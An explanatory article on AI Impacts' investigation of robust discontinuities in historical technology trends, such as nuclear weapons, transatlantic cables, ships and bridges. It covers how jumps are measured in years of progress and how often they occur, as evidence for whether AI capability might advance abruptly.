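# Robust discontinuities in technological progress, as measured by AI Impacts

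## What a discontinuity is and how to measure one

A technological discontinuity is an abrupt jump in a measure of technological progress, such as the speed of an Atlantic crossing or the energy in a kilogram of explosive. The research group AI Impacts measured the size of these jumps in years. For each new record, its researchers worked out how many years the earlier trend would have needed to make the same progress, then subtracted the years that had actually passed. They counted the jump as a discontinuity if the result was ten years or more. Between about 2015 and 2020, they applied this method to 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology, from the heights of buildings to the ratings of chess programs. Here, a metric is the quantity being measured, and a trend is the record of one metric over time.

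### The project and its question

Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started AI Impacts, which is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, in 2014 to collect and organise what people know about the likely effects of human-level AI. The group began studying the history of technologies such as ships and explosives because of a disagreement about AI. Some observers expected a massive leap in AI capability because a single insight can transform software, a new algorithm needs no factories, and AI might speed up its own development. Grace (2015) argued that it was worth settling early whether AI would advance abruptly, since the answer affects which other evidence is useful. Forecasters can extrapolate from the performance of current systems or the rate at which automation replaces workers if AI advances gradually, but these indicators are much less informative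 if it advances abruptly.

If technologies have rarely jumped in the past, that is a reason to expect AI not to jump either, unless something sets AI apart. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI across the board) begins with the base rate, meaning how often jumps happen in comparable technologies, and then turns to arguments about AI in particular. Estimating a base rate requires a measure that works across very different technologies. Pounds of cotton and knots of ship speed have no common unit, but a researcher can convert progress in either one into years.

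AI Impacts published its first case, *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014), on the last day of 2014, and the project's main page, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the following February. That August, AI Impacts (2015) offered $50 to $500 for each good new example, preferably one that affected a broad category of things, took less than a year and exceeded twenty times normal annual progress. The only two good examples the group knew of at the time were nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance at unusually warm temperatures. Hsu's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, a report on the bounty for *Discover* magazine, already gave the thresholds of ten and a hundred years that the project kept to the end.

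The bounty closed in November 2016. By then, several people had worked on the cases using somewhat different methods, and in 2019 the group tried to make those methods consistent across the collection. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported the results in April 2020, including ten events that each produced a large and robust discontinuity in at least one trend. Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo were the primary authors.

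### From an invention to a metric

According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers began with about ninety suggestions of technologies or trends that might have jumped. These came from the bounty, questions on Facebook and Quora, and personal contacts. The researchers also searched Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs and noted what the graphs were about. They left about fifty of the suggestions unexamined or incomplete. Because they were looking for jumps, the sample leans towards trends that contain them, which matters a good deal when estimating how common jumps are.

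A suggestion usually named an invention, and an invention has no single rate of progress. The cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from the seeds, shows how much room this leaves. AI Impacts listed eight metrics that a better gin might improve:

- the most cotton that a gin can clean in a minute in an ideal laboratory test
- the amount that users actually clean in a day
- that daily amount divided by the number of workers
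- the same figure adjusted for the quality of both cotton and worker
- the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton
- the number of injuries to workers
- the prevalence of gins
- the value of cotton

A machine can improve sharply on some metrics while staying the same or getting worse on others. Eli Whitney's gin of 1793, which popular histories credit with transforming the cotton economy of the American South, produced a lot of fibre but damaged it. In *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning*, AI Impacts most wanted to track the cost of producing a given value of cotton, since that is closest to what gin users cared about, but could not find the data. It used pounds ginned per person per day as a proxy, because that metric is simple and contemporary sources often reported it. The proxy leaves out the price of the machine, the skill of the operator,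 the oxen or water wheel that may have replaced human effort, the risk of injury and the quality of the fibre. AI Impacts could reason about cost only indirectly. Most plantations had one of the new gins within about five years, but older foot-powered gins stayed in use until the mid-1860s, which suggests that the new gins were not radically cheaper for everyone. AI Impacts tentatively doubted that Whitney's gin was a large discontinuity in cost.

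The researchers favoured metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump and those with easily available data. They excluded some that would jump for uninteresting reasons, including metrics contrived to show a jump. The group's examples include the weekly rate of seltzer delivery to Grace's street around the time her household discovered the cheapest grocery. They also excluded near-copies of metrics already known to jump, because counting both would add nothing. For example, if explosive power per gram jumps, explosive power per gram divided by the number of people needed to set off the bomb probably jumps too.

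### Gathering the record

For each metric, the researchers either used an existing dataset or searched until they had most of the readily available data. They searched hardest in the years just before an apparent jump, because a missing record there can make steady progress look like a jump. For each date, they entered the highest figure they were confident of. If a metric was between 10 and 12 units in 1909, they entered 10, though they might note the 12 if it seemed likely and changed the result for the next point. If they knew only that an advance came between 2010 and 2015, they dated it 2015.

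Such decisions can change the result considerably, as the cotton gin record shows. Most of the surviving claims are second- or third-hand. Whitney estimated that two people using his machine could gin 2,500 pounds a day, or 1,250 pounds each, but credible figures for later and better versions are below 400. The researchers excluded his claim and estimated that his gin was 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend. If they had accepted it, the estimate would have been about 65 years.

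### Choosing the earlier trend

The size of a discontinuity in years depends on what the earlier trend is taken to be. The researchers chose the trend again at each point, using only the data up to then, although their choice seldom changed within one dataset. They assumed that progress was either linear, adding a constant amount each year, or exponential, growing by a constant percentage, unless the data very clearly followed another shape. They generally treated data that did not curve upwards as linear, and leaned towards exponential when the shape was ambiguous.

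AI Impacts also had to choose where the trend began. Suppose a record is almost flat from 1900 to 1967 and then climbs steeply. A researcher judging a new point in 1992 may reasonably base the expected rate only on the years since 1967. But it is hard to know when a faster rate has become established, since a single high point may be a one-off. AI Impacts therefore kept its expectations unchanged after one jump. After two in a row, it measured the third point against a new, faster trend. A lasting change of pace can thus count as two discontinuities before the baseline changes.

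A foot-powered cotton gin from 1747 and a mill-powered one that Joseph Eve built in 1788 were each more than a thousand years ahead of the very slow trend before them. The researchers then measured Whitney's gin against the much faster rate of progress between 1747 and 1788. They warned that both earlier jumps could simply reflect their own ignorance of eighteenth-century gins.

AI Impacts calculated the rate of progress within the chosen stretch from its first and last points, rather than fitting a line through all the points. They had already judged that the stretch fit well enough, so they considered its average rate a reasonable estimate of the progress to expect in a year. This keeps the arithmetic simple, but an error in either end point directly affects the rate, because the points in between aren't used to offset it.

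Calculating a rate takes two points, so the researchers did not score a record with fewer than two predecessors. They also left out points whose values were too ambiguous, or where they suspected that earlier data were missing. Occasionally they could use other data to fill a gap. They had no long record of the world's largest ships against which to judge the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of 1858, but they did have one for the Royal Navy's largest battleships. Three years before the *Great Eastern*, the world's largest ship was only about 4 percent larger than the largest of these battleships. Because the world's largest ship can never be smaller than the largest battleship, the overall trend up to that point cannot have been much steeper than the naval one, so the researchers could use the naval rate in its place.

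### Computing the size

Call the first point of the chosen trend (t0, m0), where t is the date and m the value of the metric. Call the last point before the new development (tl, ml), and the new development itself (t1, m1). If progress was linear, the size of the discontinuity in years is:

size = (m1 − ml) / [(ml − m0) / (tl − t0)] − (t1 − tl)

The expression in square brackets is the earlier rate of progress per year. Dividing the new gain by that rate converts it into years of progress, and the last term subtracts the years that actually passed. AI Impacts illustrated this with a metric that stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and subtracting the five years that passed leaves a 95-year discontinuity.

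If progress was exponential, the logarithm of the metric rises in a straight line, and each difference in m becomes a difference in its logarithm:

size = (log m1 − log ml) / [(log ml − log m0) / (tl − t0)] − (t1 − tl)

The credible record for cotton ginning grew from 32.5 pounds per person per day in 1747 to 125 pounds in 1788, or about 3.3 percent a year. An improved version of Whitney's gin reached 333 pounds in 1795. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken about 30 years instead of seven, so the improved gin was a 23-year discontinuity. No credible figure survives for the original 1793 machine. It was 25 years ahead of the trend if it was as good as the improved version, and 13 years ahead if it made only half of the gain. This is why the published range is 10 to 25 years.

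With a linear trend, the same three numbers put the improved gin 85 years early, since productivity rose by about 2.3 pounds a year between 1747 and 1788. The starting point affects the result even more. The full record begins at one pound a day in 4000 BC, and an exponential trend drawn from there would make the gin a jump of nearly 1,200 years. For nuclear weapons, the exponential formula gives roughly 6,800 years and the linear one about 3.8 million. Grace noted in 2015 that a linear trend would make this case far more extreme. The size in years therefore depends on the chosen baseline, and a small advance on a nearly stagnant trend can equal more years of progress than a great advance on a fast one.

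Subtracting the elapsed years keeps delayed progress from counting as a discontinuity. If the metric that rises by two units a year stalls for a century and then gains 200 units at once, the gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Since 100 years have also passed, the size of the discontinuity is zero. The jump only returns the metric to its old trend, though it may look dramatic on a graph.

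The formula breaks down when the earlier rate of progress is zero, because any progress then amounts to infinitely many years at that rate. This happens with every new product. The first scooter of a new brand, for example, takes the number of such scooters from zero to one. AI Impacts treated these beginnings as a separate phenomenon and limited its base rate to jumps in progress already under way.

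### Classes of discontinuity

AI Impacts called a discontinuity moderate if it was 10 to 100 years and large if it was 100 years or more. The imaginary jump from 600 to 800 units is a discontinuity of 95 years, so it is moderate.

A researcher looked at each discontinuity and labeled it "robust" if it seemed a clear divergence from an established trend. This judgment is separate from the two formulas, which give a number even when the earlier points are so few or scattered that a new point off the line is not very surprising. The researchers did not require a jump to survive every reasonable way of fitting the trend. Grace kept the estimate that Whitney's gin was a moderate discontinuity, but considered the trend too noisy and the data too dubious to call it robust.

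## Deciding whether a jump is robust

AI Impacts worded its standard for a robust discontinuity in two ways. On the project's main page, it requires a "clear divergence from the past trend". Grace requires a jump "clearly outside plausible extrapolations of the past trend".

These wordings usually give the same answer, but they can differ when the earlier record is sparse or uneven. A "clear divergence" seems to require an established trend, but a big enough jump can fall outside every plausible extrapolation even if the trend is unclear. Grace notes that a jump from a very ambiguous trend can still count, but has to be larger.

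### Who judged, and what they recorded

Grace made the judgments herself and entered them in the project's spreadsheet, in a column headed "Clear trend divergence?". Other columns show whether at least five data points came before the jump, whether the metric had improved in the previous twenty years, and why a jump seemed unimpressive, but none of these was a formal requirement. For example, the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) was far faster than any aircraft that could have carried a weapon across the Atlantic, and Grace counted this jump as robust. According to a note in the spreadsheet, the earlier record was not a clear trend, but the jump was very big compared with any plausible one.

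AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* uses "robust" in another sense, closer to a formal test. The researchers fitted a few linear trends to the record of the world's longest bridge spans, and five of the eight discontinuities exceeded ten years under every trend. Only one of these five, the George Washington Bridge in New York, met Grace's standard, which is the project's main sense of "robust". The spreadsheet lists sparse data or an unclear trend as the reason for rejecting the other four.

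### Nuclear weapons

The jump from nuclear weapons is so large that the choice of trend hardly affects whether it counts as robust. AI Impacts measured it by relative effectiveness, the mass of TNT that would produce the same explosion as a unit mass of the explosive. Gunpowder scored about 0.5 in the year 800. Hexanitrobenzene, the most powerful explosive before the atomic bomb, scored 1.85 in 1942. Fat Man, the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, scored about 4,500.

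Between 800 and 1942, relative effectiveness grew by about 0.11 percent a year. Fat Man multiplied the record by about 2,400, which would have taken roughly 6,805 years at that rate but took three, so the discontinuity is about 6,800 years. If progress was linear instead, the record had been rising by about 0.0012 a year, and the same gain equals about 3.8 million years of progress.

AI Impacts left out many explosives between gunpowder and hexanitrobenzene, but checked that none of them exceeded hexanitrobenzene. With an exponential trend that ignores gunpowder, the jump still equals more than 3,000 years of progress. The comparison slightly understates the jump because it counts the mass of the whole nuclear bomb but only the explosive material in a conventional one.

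However, the first nuclear weapons seem to have cost more than conventional explosives for the same explosive energy. The pilot who carried Fat Man reportedly put its price at about $25 million, or $335 million in 2014 dollars. Its explosion was equal to about 20,000 tons of TNT, so this comes to $16,800 per ton. If the full cost of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that developed the bombs, is divided among the nine built by the end of the 1946 tests, the average is about $111,000 per ton. TNT cost about $10,500 per ton in 1920, and ammonium nitrate with the same explosive energy cost about $5,600.

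These figures are rough, and those for conventional bombs count only the explosive. AI Impacts also had no long record of prices from which to calculate a discontinuity. Still, it found no clear sign that early nuclear weapons made explosions cheaper.

Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, considered why cost might advance more smoothly than power. One possibility is that people start a project as soon as it is barely worth the money, so sudden large drops in cost are rare. She doubted that this explained the nuclear case, because nobody had earlier rejected the bomb as too expensive. A few years before, even physicists generally thought it impossible. Another possibility is that people search harder for small improvements in what they care about most. Grace thought the nuclear case gave this some support, since buyers of explosives care more about cost than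 weight. However, cost per ton leaves out the cost of delivery. One aircraft could deliver an atomic bomb, while the same explosive power in small bombs required many aircraft and crews, so the total cost of an attack may have fallen more abruptly.

*What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) attributed the jump in power mainly to physics. A kilogram of material typically stores about a hundred thousand times as much nuclear energy as chemical energy. This gap does not guarantee an abrupt jump, because a new technology can work badly at first. For example, the first turbojet cars to beat cars with internal combustion engines were not much faster, although turbojets then improved more quickly. Grace argued that nuclear bombs could not start out weak, because a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material.

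A reader objected in the comments that weak nuclear bombs are possible, such as the American Davy Crockett, which had a yield of only about ten tons of TNT. Another reader replied that such a weapon is also small, so its power per kilogram is much closer to that of other nuclear weapons. It remained unclear whether a weak bomb would have been much easier to build in the 1940s. AI Impacts' case study emphasizes the gap between chemical and nuclear energy more than the chain reaction.

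Spending also rose abruptly. The United States spent roughly 1 percent of one year's economic output on the bomb over a few years. Grace suspected that the money mostly sped up the project, because the discovery happened to come just before the largest war in history. If so, a slower and cheaper project would have produced the same jump later. She called her explanations speculative.

### The ten events

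Grace lists ten events, including nuclear weapons, as causing large robust discontinuities. The table gives the size of each discontinuity and the records just before and after it.

| Event | Metric | Change in the record | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, Egypt, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | 13 to 62.5 metres | about 8,500 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size, by tonnage or displacement | 3,853 to 22,990 tons (tonnage) | 416 or 407 |
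| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 14 to 455 knots | about 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Same as above | 455 to about 35,400 knots | about 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 17 to 42.3 kilometres | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of passengers, and of military payloads, across the Atlantic | 26 to 106 knots | 351 |
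| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | 1,850 to 3,501 feet | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Relative effectiveness of explosives | 1.85 to 4,500 | about 6,800 |
| First ICBM, 1957 | Speed of military payloads across the Atlantic | 288 to about 10,000 knots | about 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 35 to 93 kelvin | 140 |

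For the *Great Eastern*, the earlier record is the Royal Navy's. Tonnage here is an old estimate of cargo capacity, and displacement is the ship's weight.

Some of these sizes apply only to a narrow use of the technology. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* uses a 140-character message, a somewhat arbitrary length. The first cable, which failed within weeks, took about 16 hours to carry a 98-word message, so a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

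The Paris Gun was a German weapon that shelled Paris from 75 miles away. Its shells were small and it could hit only city-sized targets, so it was mainly useful for frightening people. Grace suggested that such a gun had been feasible for some time, but nobody had thought it worth building. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2018) also acknowledges that the researchers may have missed other high-firing guns between 1900 and 1918. It considers these unlikely to rule out at least a moderate discontinuity, which is a weaker claim than the 227-year discontinuity in the table.

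For the ICBM, the main uncertainty is the missile's speed. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates that it was at least 5,000 knots and probably closer to 10,000. The missile would be less than a century ahead of the linear trend the researchers chose only if it flew slower than 2,314 knots, which is too slow to cross the ocean. The jump is therefore robust to errors in the speed, but not to a different choice of trend.

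### Why other large jumps failed

Columbus's second voyage, in 1493, averaged 5.8 knots, compared with 3.3 on his first, which put it 1,465 years ahead of the trend in transatlantic speed. That trend had only two points, his first crossing and an estimate for Viking ships around the year 1000. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* suggests ordinary reasons for the improvement: his crew had more experience, they intended this time to reach the place where they landed, and crossing times vary anyway. With a longer history of crossings, the first voyage would probably not have set a record.

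The argon flash, an intense artificial light source from 1943, was about 1,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in light intensity. It was about 45 times as intense as the previous record. Grace did not count the jump as robust because the earlier trend had only four data points, going back to the fifth century BC. Progress sped up at about that time, from roughly half a percent a year to an average of 90 percent a year over the next 65 years, mostly because of lasers.

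The printing press did not count as a robust discontinuity, partly because the data points were so far apart. The researchers estimated how many books Western Europe had produced in the previous hundred years, usually at intervals of a century. At that spacing, a lead of a century over the trend is not very surprising. The figure for 1500 was 180 years ahead, but those for 900, 1200 and 1550 were also more than a century ahead. Book prices fell sharply after the press arrived, but they had apparently fallen about as much when paper replaced parchment. The press had a clearer effect on the growth rate of book production, as the doubling time fell from 104 years to 43.

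AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* compares the Eiffel Tower both with the tallest structure ever built and with the tallest one standing at the time. The tower was a robust discontinuity only on the second measure, where the jump was smaller. The all-time record had barely moved since Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. The tower raised it from 169 to 300 metres, about 9,400 years ahead of a linear trend that began in 10,000 BC. Grace did not consider this jump robust, because there had been little ongoing progress.

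The record for structures still standing had been broken more in recent years, because tall medieval spires had been damaged and not replaced, so nineteenth-century churches could set new records at lower heights. Between 1874 and 1884, this record rose by about 2.2 metres a year, so the tower was only 54 years ahead of that trend. Grace judged this jump robust, though it is marked as a bit questionable in the spreadsheet because the recent trend had only four points.

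These judgments are not always easy to reconcile. Grace accepted the Pyramid of Djoser, even though the earlier trend had only three points spread over 6,000 years and no progress in the previous thirteen centuries. Another column of the spreadsheet records whether each jump looks impressive relative to "a going trend", and Djoser is the only one of the ten events marked "no". Grace rejected the next pyramid, at Meidum, because it was unclear how the trend should continue after Djoser. But she accepted the second telegraph cable, which also came straight after a huge jump. She may have accepted Djoser and the second cable because their jumps were so large. Djoser was almost five times as tall as the previous record, and the second cable was 78 times as fast as the first.

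### Trying other trend shapes

AI Impacts used an exponential trend for Djoser, the *Great Eastern* and nuclear weapons, and a linear one for the other seven events. In the table below, the exponential sizes for those seven are recalculated from the dates and values in the spreadsheet and are not AI Impacts' headline results. The last column gives the weight, from 0 to 1, that the researchers gave to an exponential trend rather than a linear one.

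| Event | Size on the linear trend, in years | Size on an exponential trend, in years | Weight on exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| First telegraph cable | about 2,085 | 203 | 0.35 |
| Second telegraph cable | about 1,335 | 12 | 0.35 |
| Paris Gun | 227 | 60 | 0.48 |
| First non-stop flight | 351 | 101 | 0.35 |
| George Washington Bridge | 132 | 54 | 0.40 |
| First ICBM | about 500 | 28 | 0.20 |
| YBa2Cu3O7 | 140 | 33 | 0.35 |

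Five of the ten events fall below 100 years, so they would be moderate discontinuities instead of large ones. The non-stop flight stays above that threshold by one year.

The George Washington Bridge shows how much the size of a jump can depend on the assumed shape of the past trend. The longest bridge span grew from 577 feet in 1826 to 1,850 feet in 1929, and two years later the George Washington Bridge added another 1,651 feet. That increase would have taken 134 years at the earlier linear rate of about 12 feet a year, but only 56 years at the equivalent exponential rate of about 1.1 percent a year. Subtracting the two years that had passed, the bridge was 132 years ahead of the linear trend or 54 years ahead of the exponential one.

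The exponential sizes are not necessarily better. For the second cable, the calculation assumes that message speeds had been growing by about 24 percent a year since 1841, but nearly all of that growth came from the first cable. For the ICBM, it assumes that aircraft speeds, which doubled between 1937 and 1945, would have kept growing at the same percentage rate. AI Impacts preferred a linear trend in all five cases, giving the exponential shape a weight of only 0.2 to 0.48. But the preference was very slight for the Paris Gun, and AI Impacts' general rule was to lean towards exponential when the shape was ambiguous.

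The spreadsheet also uses these weights to combine the linear and exponential sizes. All ten events remain above 100 years with an ordinary weighted average, though the bridge is only at 101. A geometric average, which reduces the influence of very large numbers, lowers the bridge to 92 years and YBa2Cu3O7 to 85.

The size of the *Great Eastern*'s discontinuity depends on a different choice, which is the type of curve fitted to earlier ships. The trend was already exponential, but AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) found that the Royal Navy's ships fitted a hyperbola well. A hyperbola rises ever more steeply towards a date at which it becomes infinite, here about 1869. On that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 years ahead in tonnage and 13 in displacement, instead of about 400. No ship built at that time could have been much further ahead, because the curve reached infinity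 within about that many years. The curve clearly did not match later ships, since none exceeded the *Great Eastern* in length until 1899. Nuño Sempere's independent investigation, *Discontinuous Progress*, put the discontinuity at about 40 years. It measured length, which grows much less than volume when a ship gets bigger in every direction.

Grace thought further corrections might well add or remove one or two events from the list of ten, but a change of more than three would have surprised her. That is a reasonable view of errors in the data, but changing only the shape of the trend can move five events out of the large class. None of the ten falls below ten years in these recalculations, although the second cable and the *Great Eastern* come close. The label "robust" is therefore evidence that a metric departed from its earlier trend, but it does not establish that the departure was worth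 a century or more of progress.

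## Estimating how common robust jumps are

AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities in its 38 trends, but they came from only 63 events, because one event can cause jumps in several trends. The ten events on Grace's list account for 14 large robust discontinuities. The Pyramid of Djoser accounts for three of these, because it broke the record on three overlapping measures of structure height. The *Great Eastern* and the first non-stop transatlantic flight account for two each, and the other seven events for one each.

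| | All | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 15 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Trends with two or more | 14 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

Grace considered events the better unit for an absolute count, because anyone can inflate the number of jumps by defining many similar trends. Trends are more useful for fractions, such as the share of trends that contain a jump.

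Requiring jumps to be robust removes 25 of the 39 large discontinuities but only three of the 15 trends that had one. The share of trends with a large jump therefore depends much less on Grace's judgments than the number of jumps does.

### What each rate divides by

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large robust discontinuity. This figure gives every trend equal weight, whether its record covers twelve thousand years of tall structures or two years of an image recognition contest. It also counts closely related trends separately. If each area of technology counts once, the share is nine of 21, or 43 percent.

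A second rate is the share of a trend's new data points that were large robust discontinuities. It averaged 1.4 percent across all trends and 4.9 percent across trends that had at least one. Both figures depend on how finely the researchers recorded the history, because each small improvement they add to a dataset makes the jumps a smaller share of it.

Large robust discontinuities occurred at an average rate of about 0.1 percent per trend per year, or 0.2 percent in trends that had at least one. If the rate were steady, a trend would have roughly a 10 percent chance of such a jump in a century. AI Impacts calculated a rate for each trend where the comparison seemed reasonable and then averaged the rates, so a short record counts as much as a long one. If one trend has a single jump in 100 years and another has none in 9,900, the average of their rates is 0.5 percent a year, but pooling their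 years gives one jump in 10,000 years, or 0.01 percent a year. When AI Impacts pooled the years of all its metrics, it got about 0.02 percent, though thousands of early years with poor data heavily influence that number.

The last rate is the share of a trend's total progress that came from large robust discontinuities. It averaged 14 percent across all trends and 38 percent across those with at least one such discontinuity. This is much higher than the rate per year because each jump covers so much progress. For example, nearly all of the gain in the explosives record between gunpowder and 1945 came from a single jump. The yearly rate is the relevant one for predicting whether a trend will jump next year, while the 14 percent figure measures how likely it is that a trend reached a given level of performance in a jump.

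### Why 32 percent is a loose upper bound

AI Impacts treats the 32 percent as a loose upper bound on how common large robust discontinuities are in similar trends, because the researchers had searched for jumps.

It is hard to know how much the selection inflated the figure, because many promising suggestions failed. For example, deaths from syphilis in the United States became much rarer around the time penicillin was introduced, but they fell fastest slightly before doctors could have used it widely, and the record contains no discontinuity of even ten years. From a tentative literature survey, Grace concluded that penicillin was probably not much more effective than the previous drug in patients who took it, though it was far less unpleasant.

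Grace at first took such failures as a sign that jumps were rare. She came to think they were more common after the project received better suggestions and found many discontinuities where nobody was particularly looking for them. She also came to think that the deliberate search had not been very effective. If so, the sample may be closer to an ordinary one than its origins suggest.

Gaps in the data, by contrast, bias the figure downward. The researchers covered only part of the history of most trends. For seven trends, they mainly checked whether one particular development could have been a jump, usually because data were hard to find, and they found no discontinuities. Excluding these seven raises the share of trends with a large robust discontinuity from 32 to 39 percent. The true frequency in ordinary trends could exceed 32 percent if missing data hid more jumps than the selection of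 trends added, but the selection is the more obvious problem.

### Sempere's sample of fifty technologies

In *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020), Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's list of histories of technology, which nobody had compiled with jumps in mind. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the discontinuities "big", or 24 percent of the sample.

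To compare this with AI Impacts' work, Sempere assumed that a more thorough investigation would find a third of the 12 to be large and robust. That would be four in 50, or 8 percent, which he rounded to a prior of about 10 percent. (A prior is a starting estimate, to be adjusted with more specific evidence. Sempere later raised his for AI.) The assumed third closely matches AI Impacts' 32 percent, so the 10 percent is not an independent check on that figure. Only the 24 percent (12 of 50) comes from Sempere's own sample, and it uses a looser standard.

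The weakness of the method is that Sempere worked quickly, mostly reading the Wikipedia article on each technology and using his best judgment, without calculating the size of any discontinuity in years. He suspected that his own interest in discontinuities made him see too many of them, and suggested pooling the judgments of many people. His standard could also differ widely from AI Impacts'. For example, he counted the MOSFET, now the standard type of transistor, as a big advance because it eventually allowed much smaller components than the earlier bipolar transistor, even though it was worse in its first years. An advance that arrives gradually after the invention would not be a discontinuity on AI Impacts' measure.

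On the other hand, Sempere could include technologies that have no good numerical record. He thought the "robust" criterion excluded too many jumps that had probably happened but left poor or ambiguous data, and he was surprised that AI Impacts had not accepted the fall in book prices after the printing press. His point is fair, since a jump that is not robust may still be real. Book prices are a less convincing example, because paper apparently brought a similar fall.

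A researcher from AI Impacts commented on Sempere's post that his estimate seemed reasonable but might be too high. The researcher explained that the 32 percent applies to cases that had already looked promising after some initial research. Sempere's quick sorting was roughly equivalent to that research, so it made sense to reduce his count of 12 big discontinuities further.

The researcher then compared the two projects directly. AI Impacts had investigated eight of the 50 technologies, and Sempere had rated seven of these as plausibly big discontinuities. AI Impacts had found discontinuities in three of these seven (about 43 percent), all of them large and robust, which suggests that a third is too low. But some entries on Sempere's list, such as robotics, are broad fields of many technologies. A field may well have a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare in each of its technologies, so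 the rate for a single technology could be much lower.

Sempere answered that eight cases were too few to show that an estimate of one third was wrong. If the true rate were 32 percent, a sample of eight would contain exactly three jumps 27 percent of the time and exactly two 28 percent of the time. He also divided his 50 entries into broad and narrow ones, and found big discontinuities in 24 percent of each group. This is some evidence against the objection about broad fields, but the groups were small and he sorted the entries partly by intuition.

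He also tried to estimate a yearly rate. The average wait from the first mention of a technology to a big discontinuity was 1,055 years, which implies a rate of about 0.1 percent a year. Sempere thought this wait too long to be informative, because people had imagined or attempted things like flight for millennia. He then left out printing and counted from 1750, or from the beginning of the technology if that was later. The average wait fell to 88 years, or a rate of roughly 1 percent a year, for technologies that have a big discontinuity. AI Impacts' nearest equivalent is 0.2 percent a year, from records that often begin long before 1750. Much of the difference may therefore come from when each project started counting.

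### Which metrics jump most

The 88 discontinuities occurred in only 20 of the 38 trends. If they had been distributed at random, about 34 trends would have had at least one. AI Impacts looked for a pattern by sorting its metrics in two ways. It separated measures of usable products, such as the size of ships, from technical measures, such as the energy of particles in an accelerator. It also separated "features" (such as ship size), which are desirable but not the technology's main purpose, from "performance proxies" (such as the amount of cotton a worker can gin in a day), which are closer to that purpose.

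| Type of metric | Trends | Discontinuities | Average per trend | Trends with at least one | Large discontinuities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 73 | 4.6 | 81% | 32 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 50% | 3 |
| Product performance proxy | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 33% | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 5 | 0.6 | 13% | 4 |

Product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities per trend, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 metrics. These counts include jumps that are not robust. Two measures of naval ship size account for 17 of the 73 discontinuities in product features, and all 17 disappear if ship size was growing hyperbolically. Four overlapping measures of height account for at least 20 more. Still, the remaining ten product features averaged more than two discontinuities each, so ships and tall structures do not entirely explain the higher average.

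One possible explanation is that engineers work less directly on features than on overall performance, which leaves more room for a sudden large improvement. Grace left open whether trends jump less when people put more effort into improving them. She also noted that product features may be easier to measure, which would make their jumps easier to find. The project had only three metrics that approximated overall value after costs. None of them had a discontinuity, but they were particularly hard to measure.

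All ten trends that looked linear at some times and exponential at others had discontinuities, while the 20 with a consistent shape were about half as likely to have one. The method partly explains this difference, because a trend that fits neither shape will often depart from a forecast based on one of them.

### Thresholds that release progress at once

Four of the ten large robust events came from three trends, all of them speeds across the Atlantic. Grace suggested a mechanism for two of these events. A new technology may improve steadily for years without affecting a record, because it does not yet meet some other requirement. When it does, all its earlier progress enters the record at once.

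Aircraft had to fly about 1,600 miles to cross the Atlantic nonstop. In 1903, the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend, too little to count as a discontinuity. But early aeroplanes could fly only hundreds of feet. Aeroplanes gained speed faster than ships did before they had the range to cross, so by the time one could make the crossing in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner.

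For the intercontinental ballistic missile, range and speed are linked by physics. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to be moving very fast to travel far. If the curvature of the Earth and air resistance are ignored, a projectile launched at 45 degrees, the angle that needs the least speed, has an average speed over the ground of

speed = √(gR / 2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and R is the distance. For 1,600 miles, this gives about 6,900 knots, in line with Grace's figure of about 7,000. The fastest aircraft in the earlier record averaged 288 knots. A missile that could cross the Atlantic in 1957 therefore had to break the speed record by a huge margin, even if rockets had been improving gradually.

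Grace pointed out that someone who followed the speeds of both rockets and aircraft could plausibly have predicted the jump. It was not inevitable, though, since aircraft might have become much faster before rockets gained enough range. A metric can therefore jump even when the technology behind it improves steadily, and such a jump can sometimes be predicted. Grace did not establish how many other jumps arose this way.

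### Jumps and changes in the rate of growth

A jump may also begin a period of faster progress. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 kelvin a year after it. The Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, set an airspeed record in 1956 that was a 19-year discontinuity, and the average annual gain in the record went from 16 to 129 miles an hour.

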